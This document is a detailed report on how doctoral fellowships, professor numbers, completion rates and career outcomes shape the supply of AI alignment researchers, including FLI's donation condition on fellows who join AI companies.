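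The US National Science Foundation (NSF) runs a much larger scheme, the Graduate Research Fellowship Program, which covers all of science and engineering. College Help Guide, an advice site, reports 2,500 awards in 2026 from nearly 14,000 applicants. Each fellow gets $37,000 a year for three years, and the university gets $16,000 a year towards tuition and fees. At MIT, somebody else must cover or waive the remaining $72,000 or so in each of those years, and the full cost of every year after that. Only US citizens, nationals and permanent residents can apply. In the Computing Research Association's 2025 survey, at least 64% of new computer science doctoral students were nonresidents.

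UKRI's training grants pay for doctoral training centres and for studentships outside them. Each centre admits a group of students each year to a shared programme. UKRI's *Guidance for training grant holders* sets the minimum stipend and limits the share of international students in each intake. The limit varies between research councils.

The British figures also show that a funder supports fewer students when the cost of each one rises faster than its budget. UKRI funded 22% fewer new doctoral students in 2024–25 than in 2015–16, although its annual spending rose by 32% in cash terms. The minimum stipend has gone up by 40% since 2021–22, an increase that students needed.

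### The condition on Buterin fellows

Anyone who accepts a Buterin Fellowship must agree to donate half of their gross pay, including stock options and bonuses, if they take a job at certain companies within two years of finishing the fellowship, even on a safety team. The money goes to a charity that the fellow and FLI both accept. The condition applies to companies that FLI considers to be racing to build artificial general intelligence or superintelligence without pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

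Fellows can still afford to take such a job. Someone earning a hypothetical $400,000 a year would give away half and keep $200,000 before tax, nearly four times MIT's doctoral stipend. The wording sets no end date for the donations, so the total cost is hard to predict. The condition doesn't apply to a fellow who spends two years elsewhere first, so it probably mainly affects the first job after the doctorate.

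FLI's reasons are that moving to one of these companies does net harm, even on a safety team, and that the field needs researchers without financial conflicts of interest. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) recommends some of these jobs but gives reasons for caution. Most roles at such a company help it build powerful systems sooner, which leaves less time to make them safe. Employees may come to take the risks less seriously because their colleagues do, and high pay makes it harder to leave.

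A charity might also favour the condition without thinking the companies harmful. After spending half a million dollars on a doctorate, it may not want to subsidise recruitment at a company that could easily have paid for the training itself. If the condition keeps a few more graduates in universities, some of them will supervise students of their own.

However, much of the important safety work happens inside these companies. 80,000 Hours points out that researchers there can get stronger models, more computing and better-informed collaborators than outside, and considers some of the safety roles among the highest-impact jobs available. The condition treats researchers on alignment teams the same as those who make models more capable. It may also discourage people from founding organisations later. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay about jobs at AI companies,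 notes that former employees generally find it easy to raise money for start-ups.

The condition probably also affects who applies. The strongest applicants tend to have other funding offers, and those who want to keep a company job open can accept one of those offers instead. A larger share of FLI's applicants would then be people who never planned to join a company, whose behaviour the condition doesn't change, and people who had no other offer.

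The two sides mainly disagree about whether safety research inside an AI company reduces risk overall. Someone who thinks it does will see the condition as discouraging useful work. There is very little evidence on how much the condition changes what people do, because there are only 17 fellows, nine of them from 2023 or later. The condition's direct effect is probably to reduce the number of research leads slightly, since a person who directs a safety team at Google DeepMind counts as a lead.

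### When a fellowship adds a place

A doctoral place needs a supervisor with time, enough money and an applicant whom the department will admit. Having plenty of one doesn't make up for a lack of another, so:

**students in a group = the smallest of (students the professor has time for, students the money can support, suitable applicants)**

Suppose a professor has time for six students, grants for four and ten suitable applicants. Money limits the group to four. If one of the applicants wins a fellowship, the professor can take a fifth student, so the fellowship adds a place.

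Now suppose the professor has the same ten applicants, but time and grants for six students. If one applicant wins a fellowship, the professor has money for seven students but still has time for only six. The fellowship pays for a student whom a grant would have covered, which at MIT frees about $81,000 a year of grant money. The professor might spend this on computing or put it towards a postdoc. A postdoc could take over some of the supervision, and the group might then grow, but that would take a couple of years and depend on what the grant allows.

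When funding limits the number of places, a fellowship may benefit an applicant other than the fellow. A student strong enough to win a national competition would often have been the professor's first choice for a grant-funded place. The fellowship lets the professor offer that place to the next applicant on the list, who would otherwise have missed out. If the grant is for work on medical imaging, the added student will probably work on that.

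A fellowship for someone who has already started is less likely to add a place. At MIT's rates, a fellowship covering a student's last three years frees about $244,000 of grant money, while a new student costs about $406,000 over five years. A cautious professor won't admit someone with only the first three years funded. An award to a fifth-year student like Gleave frees so little money that it is very unlikely to lead to a new admission.

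On this reasoning, the Open Phil fellowship probably added few places. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, told students who already had funding that they were welcome to apply. This suited Open Philanthropy's other aims of building a community and interesting strong machine learning students in the long-term effects of AI. But fellows could work on any topic in AI, so even the places it did add were not all in alignment.

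The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 fellowship probably adds almost no doctoral places. *Apply to the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship by November 16th* asked for applicants who were enrolled in a doctorate or expected to be. At least nine of the 14 people chosen were already doctoral students, and one of those had an NSF fellowship. Somebody else was already paying for these students' places, though the fellowship's money for computing and conferences may well improve their research.

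The Buterin Fellowship is the most likely of the three to add places. According to Oregon State University's summary, *AI Existential Safety PhD Fellowship 2026*, the 2026 call was for students who planned to work on existential safety and for existing students who would otherwise have had no funding for that work. But most good American departments fund the doctoral students they admit, so some of the new students would have had a place anyway.

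If we guess that a fifth of the 40 Open Phil fellowships and half of the 12 that FLI funded alone each added a place, then fellowships have added 14 places since 2018, a little more than two groups of six students. If all 52 had added a place, the total would still be fewer than nine such groups.

The funders could replace this guess with a measurement. They know who just missed an award, and could find out how many of those people started a doctorate on alignment anyway, in whose group and with whose money. If nearly all of them did, the fellowships added few places. This count would miss anyone who got a place because a fellowship had freed up grant money, so the funders would also have to ask supervisors whom they admitted with that grant money.

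### Are applicants the limit?

Recent American figures suggest that a shortage of applicants would not stop extra money from adding doctoral places. In the Computing Research Association's set of 63 departments, doctoral applications rose 78% between 2022 and 2025, from 19,913 to 35,490, even though the 2025 intake in computer science was 15% smaller than the year before. In the association's broader sample of 119 departments, the intake fell 12.8%, from 3,419 to 2,982. The association expects the smaller intake to reduce the number of doctorates awarded in the early 2030s.

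These figures don't show by themselves that money was short. Many of the applications come from the same people, and international ones made up 87% of the increase. Some students with offers may have been unable to get a visa or may have chosen another country, even when a professor had the money and time to supervise them. The association lists visa and immigration problems among the likely causes of the wider fall in computing enrolment.

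The figures for autumn 2026 are better evidence, because they count the students universities accepted rather than those who arrived. Miller and Smith report in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that 55 leading American universities accepted 15% fewer doctoral applicants across all subjects than a year earlier. International applications fell by 21%, which could explain part of the drop. But the universities also accepted fewer domestic applicants, even though domestic applications rose by 3%.

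Miller and Smith work for the AAU, which lobbies for federal research funding, so they have an interest in blaming the cuts on problems with that funding, but their explanation does fit the domestic figures. They also report that some universities now let a department admit a doctoral student only if it already has the research money or another source of support. An outside fellowship should count as such a source, at least for the years it covers.

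A fellowship is therefore more likely to add a place in 2026 than in 2021, when professors could rely more on their grants. The exceptions are well-known alignment professors with philanthropic grants and full groups, who lack time rather than money. FLI has paused its programme at a time when each award would probably achieve more than before. The best use of a new fellowship may be to support a student of a less famous professor who has two students and would like four.

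### Paying the professor instead

A donor who mainly wants to add places could give the money to a professor as a gift for research assistants. MIT's 55% tuition subsidy also applies to students paid from such gifts, so each one costs the donor about $81,000 a year before any overhead, compared with about $125,000 for a student doing the same work on an outside fellowship. The same donation would therefore pay for about 50% more students as a gift. The extra cost of a fellowship goes largely to the university, which no longer has to subsidise that student's tuition. The MIT Graduate Student Union's *MIT can afford to give grad workers a living wage* puts MIT's tuition income from students on outside fellowships at $59.3 million.

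The advantage may shrink because MIT is reducing its central funding for the subsidy and will review the arrangement at the end of the 2028 financial year. Other universities have different rules. At a university with low fees, such as Glasgow, there is much less tuition to save.

A gift to a professor also gives the donor less control than a fellowship, because the professor, rather than the funder, chooses the student. That is reasonable if the professor's whole group works on alignment. If the group works mostly on other things, the professor could spend the gift on a student with little interest in AI safety, unless the donor attached conditions.

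### Freedom to choose a topic

A fellowship can also add an alignment researcher without adding a doctoral place. For example, a student in a robotics group might want to study how to detect deception in language models, but their supervisor's grant is for warehouse robots. The supervisor is willing to help but can't charge that work to the grant. If a fellowship funds the student instead, they can study deception while keeping the same place.

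Letting students choose their own research questions may have been the more important effect of the early fellowships, when few professors had grants for alignment. It also suits the training of research leads, because it gives students practice at choosing questions. Open Phil fellows had a broad mandate to think about which kinds of AI research would be most valuable, while a research assistant funded by a grant can put off that question until the grant ends.

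A student who doesn't have to teach gains time as well. If a teaching assistantship took 15 hours a week for 30 weeks a year, two years of it would take 900 hours, or nearly half a year of full-time work. Some teaching is useful practice for a future professor, but 900 hours is probably more than they need.

The freedom has drawbacks. The student in the robotics group has a supervisor who knows little about language models and may be a poor judge of whether the work would make AI safer. The funder may also restrict the topic. FLI supports only research on existential safety, and its definition excludes work on self-driving car accidents or on general AI capabilities unless that work is part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. The Cooperative AI Foundation's first fellowships were renewable each year on condition that the student still worked on cooperative AI, so a student who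 moved to another area of AI safety could have lost the award.

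## How many graduates would a given number of professors produce in a decade?

An established alignment professor who admits one doctoral student a year would produce about eight graduates in a decade, and a newly appointed one about four. Both figures assume that 80% of students finish and that finishing takes six years. Twenty-five professors would therefore produce 100 to 200 graduates, depending on how many are new. Six years is close to the figure in US surveys, but 80% is probably optimistic.

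### From group size to graduates per year

A professor with six doctoral students, the working estimate for an alignment group, would produce one graduate a year if each doctorate took six years and every student finished. The actual rate will be lower because some students will leave without a degree, and until they go they take up places that future graduates could have had.

A result from queueing theory called Little's law deals with this. When a group stays roughly the same size from year to year:

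**students enrolled = students admitted per year × average years enrolled**

If a professor admits one student a year for a century and students stay 5.4 years on average, the 100 students spend a total of 540 years in the group. The group therefore averages 5.4 students at a time. Some students can stay one year and others nine without changing this result, as long as the 5.4-year average includes dropouts.

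The graduates come from the same yearly intake:

**graduates per year = students admitted per year × completion rate**

To get the average years enrolled, one also needs to know how long dropouts stay. Sowell (2008), in *Ph.D. Completion and Attrition*, gives yearly losses for about 12,000 students who started doctorates in all subjects between 1992 and 1995. By the end of the third year 20% had left, and by the end of the tenth 31% had. If people leave halfway through a year on average, the typical dropout in these figures stayed about three years. With 80% of students finishing after six years and 20% leaving after three:

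**average years enrolled = (0.8 × 6) + (0.2 × 3) = 5.4**

A group of six therefore admits 6 ÷ 5.4 = 1.11 students a year and produces 1.11 × 0.8 = 0.89 graduates a year.

Dividing group size by time to degree gives 1.0 graduates a year, which is too high. Multiplying that by the completion rate gives 0.8, which is too low, because a new student takes the place of one who drops out after three years. Both errors grow as more students drop out. At a completion rate of 60%, a group of six produces 0.75 graduates a year, while the two shortcuts give 1.0 and 0.6.

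These assumptions imply 5.4 ÷ 0.8 = 6.75 enrolled students for each yearly graduate, slightly fewer than the 7.4 in the Computing Research Association's set of 63 departments. The association reports that computer science enrolment in those departments grew by 24.8% between 2020 and 2025, so many of their students started too recently to have graduated. At 7.4 students per yearly graduate, a group of six students would produce 0.81 graduates a year.

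### How long a computing doctorate takes

The best current figure for the length of a doctorate comes from a US government survey of people who received doctorates in 2024, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*. The median time in computer science was 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, 6.8 from the start of any graduate study, and 8.0 from the bachelor's degree. The 5.7-year figure is the relevant one here, since a student doesn't occupy a place in the professor's group while taking a master's degree elsewhere.

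The median time from starting graduate school to earning a doctorate in computing fell from 7.8 years for 2018 graduates to 7 years for 2023 graduates, according to the National Academies.

Little's law uses the mean, however, and a few very slow students pull the mean above the median. The Computing Research Association's *Time to Degree in Computing* (2014) covered US doctorates earned by Americans and foreigners from 2004 to 2012. A quarter of graduates finished more than ten years after first entering graduate school, and a tenth finished more than 14 years after. Many of them had probably taken time off or studied part-time, so they may have needed little supervision in some of those years.

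Canadian data give a rough idea of the gap between the mean and median time to finish a doctorate. Statistics Canada's *The doctoral degree experience in Canada* (2025) followed students who started doctorates in 2011–12. In STEM fields, including computing, 22% had graduated after four years, 47% after five, 64% after six and 79% after ten. Those who finished within ten years took a median of about five years and a mean of about five and a half. Adding the same half-year to the American median of 5.7 years gives a little over six, so six is a reasonable round number for the United States.

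### How many students finish

The data on completion rates are older, because measuring a rate means following a class of students for about ten years. Yearly totals can't replace that tracking. The association's 63 departments awarded 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025 but admitted only about 1,230 new doctoral students in 2020. Many of the 2025 graduates must have started in other years, and some probably transferred from master's programmes.

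The lowest measured completion rate comes from a Council of Graduate Schools project that included 17 computing programmes. The Computing Research Association reports that 41.5% of the computing students finished within ten years, compared with 63.6% of engineering students. A quarter of the computing students left in the first two years. The ten years included the dot-com boom, when students had unusually good job offers. AI students have such offers now, so this result may be more relevant than its age suggests.

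Students who started a few years later at the University of California were more likely to finish. Of those who entered engineering and computer science in 2000–02, 66% finished within ten years, up from 57% of the 1996–98 entrants, according to the university's *Doctoral Persistence and Completion Rates* (2014). International students finished more often than domestic ones (70% against 61%). Most new computing doctoral students in the United States now come from abroad, which should raise the average if that difference persists. The university's completion rate across all subjects has since risen from 67% to 75%, according to its *Accountability Report 2026*. If the rate for engineering and computer science rose by the same eight percentage points, it would be about 74%.

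Duke University's *By the Numbers* (2024) reports that 64% of students in a single computer science department received doctorates and 14% left with a master's degree. The other 22% may include people who are still studying. HEFCE (2013), then the funding body for universities in England, projected how many doctoral students across all subjects would eventually qualify. Times Higher Education's *PhD completion rates, 2013* (2013) reported the projections.

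| Students | Country | Started | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 computing programmes (Computing Research Association) | United States | 1992–95 | 41.5% in ten years |
| Engineering and computer science (University of California Office of the President) | United States | 2000–02 | 66% in ten years |
| One computer science department (Duke University) | United States | not stated | 64% |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (Statistics Canada) | Canada | 2011–12 | 79% in ten years |
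| All subjects (Times Higher Education) | England | 2009–10 | 70% in seven years, 78% in 25 (projected) |

For American computing PhDs, a completion rate between 65% and 75% looks more likely than 80%. Alignment professors' students may finish at a higher rate, since many of these professors have far more applicants than places, but nobody seems to have published their rate. The examples below still use 80% because it is easy to scale. At 70%, every total would be an eighth lower.

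A drop in the completion rate reduces the number of graduates less if the professor replaces students who leave. If completion falls from 80% to 65%, a professor who admits a fixed number of students produces 19% fewer graduates, while one who keeps the group at 5.4 students produces 11% fewer.

### One professor over ten years

An established professor who admits one student a year already has students at every stage when the decade begins, so one student is due to finish in each of the ten years. If 80% of them graduate, the professor produces 10 × 0.8 = 8 graduates in the decade.

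A new professor's first student starts at the beginning of year one and graduates at the end of year six. The fifth intake finishes at the end of year ten. Later intakes are still studying when the decade ends, so the professor produces 5 × 0.8 = 4 graduates, all of them in the second half. That is half as many as an established group produces in a decade, but by year six the new group graduates students at the same rate.

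Professors who started a few years before the decade fall in between. Each year of head start adds 0.8 graduates, up to five years. A professor who took a first student three years before the decade began would produce 6.4.

Four graduates is about right for a new professor's first ten years, even though students don't all finish after exactly six years. If one student from each year's intake eventually graduated, on the Canadian timetable, the professor would have 4.4 graduates by the end of year ten, because some students from the sixth and seventh intakes would finish early. Shifting the timetable a year later, to bring it nearer to American practice, lowers the figure to 3.6.

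A new professor's total depends on how fast they recruit at the start. Admitting two students in each of the first three years would give 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 graduates by the end of year eight, but the professor would need money for six students almost at once, and the early ones would have no older students to learn from. A professor who spends the first year teaching and applying for grants, and admits nobody until the second, would produce 3.2.

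Shorter doctorates would also increase the number of graduates a new professor produces. If students took four years, as some European programmes expect, seven intakes could finish within the decade and the professor would produce 5.6 graduates instead of four. An established professor who still admitted only one student a year would produce no more graduates than before, although the group would shrink and leave room to admit more students.

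The average computing professor produces fewer graduates than this established professor. At the Taulbee survey's median of 0.45 doctorates per professor per year, a professor would produce 4.5 graduates in a decade. The average professor admits well under one student a year. The 0.45 rate is for 2025, when the 63 departments awarded 16.1% more computer science doctorates than in 2024. With the same number of professors, the 2024 rate would have been about 0.39. An active alignment group probably produces more than the average, but the average is a reason not to assume that every new appointment will lead to a group of five or six.

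### Twenty-five, fifty or a hundred professors

The table multiplies these results by the number of professors. Its last column uses the Taulbee rate for everyone, whether new or established.

| Alignment professors | All new | Half new, half established | All established | At 0.45 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 113 |
| 50 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 225 |
| 100 | 400 | 600 | 800 | 450 |

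The first row is closest to the present situation. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) lists about a dozen active university groups under a named professor, plus two university centres that may each contain several more. The list is probably incomplete.

Eleven of those 12 groups date from 2022 or earlier. If they have admitted students steadily since then, they will count as established in a decade that starts in 2027, so the fourth column applies to existing professors and the second to any additional ones. Twenty-five established professors would produce 200 graduates over the decade. Appointing another 25 at the start would raise the total to 300. Doubling the number of professors would therefore increase the number of graduates by only 50%, and the rest of the benefit would come after 2036.

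A professor who switches to alignment from another field may produce graduates sooner than a newly appointed one, because some of the group's existing students may be willing to change topic too. If a third-year student switches, the first alignment graduate could finish in about three years instead of six. That student would have had less training in alignment and may have to abandon work that was nearly ready for a thesis.

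### When professors leave

Suppose a professor leaves for a company at the end of year five and admits nobody afterwards. An established professor will already have produced four graduates, and four of the students still in the group would normally graduate by year ten. A new professor will have produced none, but four of their students would also normally graduate by then. In both cases, the decade's total depends on how many of those four still finish.

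| Professor who leaves after five years | All finish | Half finish | None finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| New | 4 | 2 | 0 |

If all of the departing professor's existing students finish, the departure doesn't reduce the decade's total, because students admitted in years six to ten would not have graduated by the end of year ten. The loss comes in the following decade, when those students would have finished. Similarly, a replacement hired in year six adds no graduates before year eleven, unless the replacement takes over some of the existing students.

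If half of a departing professor's students still finish, each departure means two fewer graduates. Five departures would reduce the total from 100 to 90 for a group of 25 new professors, and from 200 to 190 for 25 established ones. The proportional loss is larger for new professors because all of their graduates are still to come.

The simplest way to protect the students is for the professor to keep a part-time university appointment until the last of them has graduated. Otherwise they need another supervisor. If a colleague who works on, say, computer vision takes them, they may still get their doctorates but move away from alignment, in which case they should not count as alignment graduates. If another alignment professor with a full group takes them, each one fills a place that a new applicant would have had. The decade's total may then stay the same, but there would be fewer graduates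 later.

There is too little evidence to estimate how often alignment professors leave. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists one closed university group, Sam Bowman's at New York University, which it dates from 2022 to 2024. If a degree takes six years, a student who joined when the group began would have had four years left when it closed. One closure among 13 groups can't establish a yearly rate, especially since a list of current organisations can easily miss groups that disappeared earlier.

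Professors also move between universities. The same list places David Krueger's group at Cambridge, though he now works in Montreal. A professor who moves can keep recruiting, but current students may have to either follow the professor abroad or stay and find a new supervisor. Even those who follow could lose months to visas and new course requirements.

### A temporary cut in admissions

A cut in admissions takes years to affect graduations. The Computing Research Association reports that in 2025 computing admissions fell by 12.8%, while total doctoral enrolment fell by only 2.2% and the number of doctorates awarded rose by 14.4%. The extra graduates came from the larger intakes of the early 2020s, so the rise in doctorates does not mean that computing departments were expanding.

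Suppose that 100 established alignment professors together normally admit 100 students and produce 80 graduates a year. If they admit 15% fewer students in years one and two, the number of graduates stays at 80 a year through year five, drops to 68 in years six and seven, and returns to 80 in year eight. Over the decade they produce 776 graduates instead of 800, a loss of 3%. Because some students finish early and others late, the real dip would be shallower and last longer.

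A complete freeze for the same two years would reduce the total by 160 graduates, or 20%. A group of 100 new professors would also produce 160 fewer graduates, but that is 40% of the 400 they would otherwise have produced. The same freeze in years six and seven would not change the decade's total for either group.

The delay also applies to new doctoral places. The National Academies estimated that a substantial rise in computing admissions in 2024 would not produce more doctorates until around 2029–30. If a doctorate takes six years, as assumed here, a fellowship that adds a place in autumn 2027 would produce a graduate in 2033, provided the student finishes.

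### How far each input moves the total

Time to degree is the only input that has been measured recently for the right subject, and only in the United States. Researchers have measured completion rates for computing, but in old cohorts or single institutions. The number of students an alignment professor takes on each year is an assumption based loosely on estimated group size, and the departure rate is a guess. The table changes one input at a time and shows the resulting number of graduates per professor over a decade. Before any change, that number is eight for an established professor and four for a new one.

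| Input | Range tried | Established | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students admitted per year | 0.75 to 1.5 | 6 to 12 | 3 to 6 |
| Completion rate | 65% to 85% | 6.5 to 8.5 | 3.3 to 4.3 |
| Time to degree | 7 to 5 years | 8 | 3.2 to 4.8 |
| Professors leaving after year five, with half their expected graduates lost | 20% to none | 7.6 to 8 | 3.6 to 4 |
| Cut of 15% in the first two intakes | yes or no | 7.8 or 8 | 3.8 or 4 |

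In this table, time to degree does not change the established professor's number of graduates because the intake stays at one student a year. If the professor instead keeps the group at 5.4 students, slower students delay new admissions. The professor then produces 7.0 graduates over the decade with a seven-year doctorate and 9.4 with a five-year doctorate.

Of the inputs, intake has the widest range and the least direct evidence for alignment groups. An intake of 0.75 to 1.5 students a year corresponds to a group of about four to eight. The lowest intake and completion rate together give about five graduates for an established professor and 2.4 for a new one, while the highest values give about 13 and 6.4. Twenty-five professors would therefore produce from 60 graduates, if all are new and both inputs are low, to about 320, if all are established and both inputs are high.

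The upper end is particularly doubtful. A professor who admits three students every two years has less time for each, and more of them might drop out as a result. The lower end could happen more easily, because a professor who is short of money may admit few students, and those students may also be more likely to leave when a company offers them a job.

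## What share of doctoral graduates go on to lead research?

Twenty-five alignment professors might produce 100 to 200 graduates in a decade, but most of those graduates will probably never run a university research group. Within ten years of graduating, about 10% to 20% of people with computing doctorates become professors who can train doctoral students. Including those who lead research in companies, nonprofits and government bodies might raise the share to between 20% and 40%. Reasonable data supports the first range, but the second depends heavily on a guess about industry.

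### The academic reproduction number

A well-known estimate of how many graduates can become professors doesn't involve following any graduates. Ghaffarzadegan, Xue and Larson (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, borrowed an idea from epidemiology, where the reproduction number (R0) is the average number of people that one patient infects. The academic reproduction number is the average number of doctoral graduates that one professor produces over a whole career:

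**R0 = (doctorates awarded per year ÷ tenured and tenure-track professors) × average career in years**

For American engineering the answer was 7.8, with a career of 20 years. If the number of posts stays constant, only one of those 7.8 graduates can take over the professor's post:

**share of graduates who can become professors = 1 ÷ R0 = 1 ÷ 7.8 ≈ 12.8%**

If 100 professors each have a 20-year career, five leave each year. At an R0 of 7.8, the 100 professors produce 39 graduates a year, so there are five vacancies for 39 people.

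R0 varies a lot by field and university. *Does Science Produce Too Many PhD Graduates?*, a Discover magazine blog post by Neuroskeptic, repeats the calculation for MIT, where 1,000 professors produced about 500 doctorates a year, and gets an R0 of 10. Within engineering, R0 ranged from 1 in mining to 19 in environmental engineering.

Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, updated the figures for 2006 to 2021. They again assumed a 20-year career, and left out 2019 because the reported numbers of professors were impossibly high. R0 for engineering averaged 8.1, which means there were enough tenure-track positions for 12.4% of graduates. The share fell from 18.5% in 2006 to 10.9% in 2014 and then changed little.

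They also give two rows for computer science, because some American universities put the subject in their engineering school and others don't. The table converts their figures into the share of graduates for whom a post would exist.

| Years | Computer science in engineering schools | Computer science elsewhere | All engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–09 | 14.2% | 14.5% | 14.3% |
| 2010–13 | 13.2% | 13.0% | 12.7% |
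| 2014–17 | 12.8% | 11.6% | 11.5% |
| 2018–21 | 12.6% | 12.1% | 11.5% |

Data from the Taulbee Survey imply a similar share for computing. At the 2025 median of 0.45 doctorates per professor per year, a professor produces nine graduates in a 20-year career, so there are professorships for 11% of them. But 2025 was a record year for doctorates. At the 2024 rate of roughly 0.39, R0 is 7.8 and the share is 12.8%, the same as for engineering in the original paper.

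### What the calculation assumes

These percentages describe how many posts fall vacant for each graduate. They depend on assumptions about posts and careers, not on records of what the graduates went on to do.

The assumption that the number of posts stays constant matters most for alignment. If universities added two posts in the example with 100 professors, there would be seven vacancies for 39 graduates, enough for 18% of them. If they cut two, the share would be 8%. In a small, growing field the effect can be much larger. Suppose 25 established alignment professors produce 200 graduates in a decade. With 20-year careers, about 12 of the 25 would leave, making room for 6% of the graduates. If the number of posts also doubled, there would be about 37 openings and the share would be 19%.

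That 6% is lower than the computing average because an established alignment professor produces about 0.8 graduates a year, which gives an R0 of 16. The more students each professor trains, the smaller the share who can take over a post in the same field. The lower share doesn't mean the students are worse, and they can also become professors in other areas of computing.

The length of a career matters too. Twenty years may seem short for someone appointed at 32 because the average has to include people who fail to get tenure or leave for a company. If careers average 30 years instead, the Taulbee rate gives an R0 of 13.5 and room for only 7% of graduates.

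Some of the vacancies also go to people who took their doctorates elsewhere. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) reports that roughly 87% of computing professors at the North American universities it covers took their doctorate at one of those universities. If outsiders fill 13% of vacancies, the Taulbee figure drops from 11% to a little under 10%. Counting graduates who become professors abroad, in business schools, or at colleges that award no doctorates would raise the figure.

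Neuroskeptic's main objection is that the approach assumes every graduate wants a professorship. This is a good objection to the claim that universities train too many people, but it doesn't change the share who become professors. If half the graduates would rather work at Google, five vacancies for 39 graduates is still 12.8%, though those who want a professorship would have about a 26% chance of getting one.

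In AI, perhaps fairly few graduates rule out a professorship. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, surveyed 254 people with recent AI doctorates from top American universities. On finishing, 80% had planned on a career in American academia and 60% on one in the private sector, so many were considering both. If 80% of graduates compete for professorships and 12.8% of all graduates get one, each competitor has a 16% chance.

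### First jobs

The Computing Research Association asks departments where their graduates go. Of the 2,093 people who received US computing doctorates in 2025, departments could report the type of employment for 1,515. Of those, 61.7% went into industry, 32.2% into academia and 2.9% into government. Another 2.4% were self-employed or doing something else, and 0.7% were unemployed.

The other 578, more than a quarter of the total, are unknown. Academia's share of the total is therefore between 23%, if none of them went into academia, and 51%, if all of them did. The true share is probably nearer 23%, because a department can find a former student more easily on another university's website than inside a company. The share also varies from year to year. In the association's set of 63 departments, academia's share of known first jobs fell from 40.1% in 2024 to 33.1% in 2025.

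"Academia" includes much more than professorships. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a US government agency, collects its data from the graduates themselves. Its *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans* covers 2,256 people who received computing doctorates in 2024. About 36% of them had a definite job in industry, 20% a definite postdoc and 17% another definite academic job. Another 22% were still looking.

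Of the people with an academic job other than a postdoc, 61.4% were on the tenure track. The share of all graduates who went straight to a tenure-track post was therefore:

**56.5% with a definite job × 30.3% of those in academia × 61.4% of those on the tenure track ≈ 10.5%**

Fewer than a third of the graduates who entered academia, including those who took postdocs, started on the tenure track, and some of those tenure-track jobs are mainly for teaching. Among all graduates with definite jobs, 16.9% expected teaching to be their main activity, but only about 11% had academic jobs off the tenure track. Most of the difference must be tenure-track professors at institutions where research is secondary, who may never supervise a doctoral student.

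Others reach the tenure track after a postdoc. Roy and colleagues cite research showing that about a third of postdocs in engineering and the physical sciences get a tenure-track post within five or six years of their doctorate. If computing postdocs do as well, they add about 6.5 percentage points (a third of 20%), bringing the total to 17%. This doesn't account for graduates who were still looking for a job or anyone who left the tenure track in the meantime.

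### Following people for longer

The best evidence on later careers comes from NCSES's *Survey of Doctorate Recipients* (2025), which follows a fixed sample of people with American doctorates every two years and adds new graduates each time. For the 2023 round, *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers, by fine field of doctorate* reports how many people with computing doctorates are employed, and *U.S. residing employed doctoral scientists and engineers in 4-year educational institutions* reports their tenure status. Dividing the number of professors in the second table by the number employed in the first gives the share who are professors.

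| Years since doctorate | Employed in the US | Tenured or tenure-track | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ten | 15,950 | 3,150 | 20% |
| More than ten | 20,450 | 6,100 | 30% |
| All | 36,350 | 9,250 | 25% |

The numbers are estimates from a sample, rounded to the nearest 50. The 20% figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. It is also slightly too low, because the two tables put people who graduated exactly ten years ago in different groups. Anyone who has left the United States is missing, which matters because about half of the graduates in this subject come from abroad.

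People who graduated 25 years ago entered a different job market, so the table's 20% for recent graduates and 30% for older ones don't show that a graduate's chances rise with age. The National Science Board's *Employed SEH doctorate recipients holding tenured and tenure-track appointments at academic institutions* (2018) uses earlier rounds of the same survey. In 1993, 55.7% of computing doctorates who had graduated three to five years earlier were tenured or on the tenure track. In 2015 the figure was 23.3%. It fluctuated in between, from 17.3% in 2001 to 45.7% in 2006 and 13.8% in 2013. Some of that variation is probably noise from small samples, and some may follow the technology industry's booms and busts. The 20% for recent graduates is the better guide to the next decade, though it could easily move by ten percentage points.

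The 20% is much higher than the 11% to 13% from R0, probably mainly because the survey counts every four-year college, while the Taulbee Survey covers only departments that award doctorates. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. The Taulbee departments that responded have 4,791 professors. If the ones that didn't respond are of similar size, there are about 7,700 in total, of whom 87%, or 6,700, trained in North America. That is about 70% of the 9,250 computing doctorates with tenured or tenure-track posts. The real share is probably lower, since some computing professors have doctorates in mathematics or engineering and the missing departments may be small. Seventy per cent of the 20% is 14%, which is close to the R0 figures.

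Individual universities have also traced their graduates, with results that are mostly higher:

- Reithmeier, O'Leary and colleagues (2019), in *The 10,000 PhDs project at the University of Toronto*, searched the internet for all 10,886 people who took a Toronto doctorate in any subject between 2000 and 2015. They found that 26% were tenure-track professors in 2016. *Making strides in doctoral-level career outcomes reporting*, a review of such projects, puts the share of graduates they managed to find at about 85%.
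- Princeton Alumni Weekly reports on people who received Princeton doctorates between 2006 and 2008. Overall, 47% held tenured or tenure-track posts, but only 30% of the engineers did, and 53% of the engineers had careers outside academia.

Both universities are prestigious, and neither result is for computing alone. Toronto's average includes the humanities, which have few industry jobs. *Canada's Talent Advantage* (University of Toronto, 2024) reports that 43% of the university's doctoral graduates in engineering, computer science and other physical sciences work in the private sector. The Princeton engineers are the closest comparison, and their 30% is probably near the most an ordinary computing department could achieve.

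### Moving between universities and companies

Few graduates who start in industry later become professors. *Career Transitions and Trajectories* (Safavi, Davoodi and Koutra, 2018) matched the dissertations of computing graduates from 50 leading American programmes to their LinkedIn profiles. The graduates finished between the 1970s and 2015. After doubtful profiles were removed, the data covered 6,781 people and 17,358 jobs. On average, 57% of each year's graduates went into industry first, 39% into academia and 4% into government.

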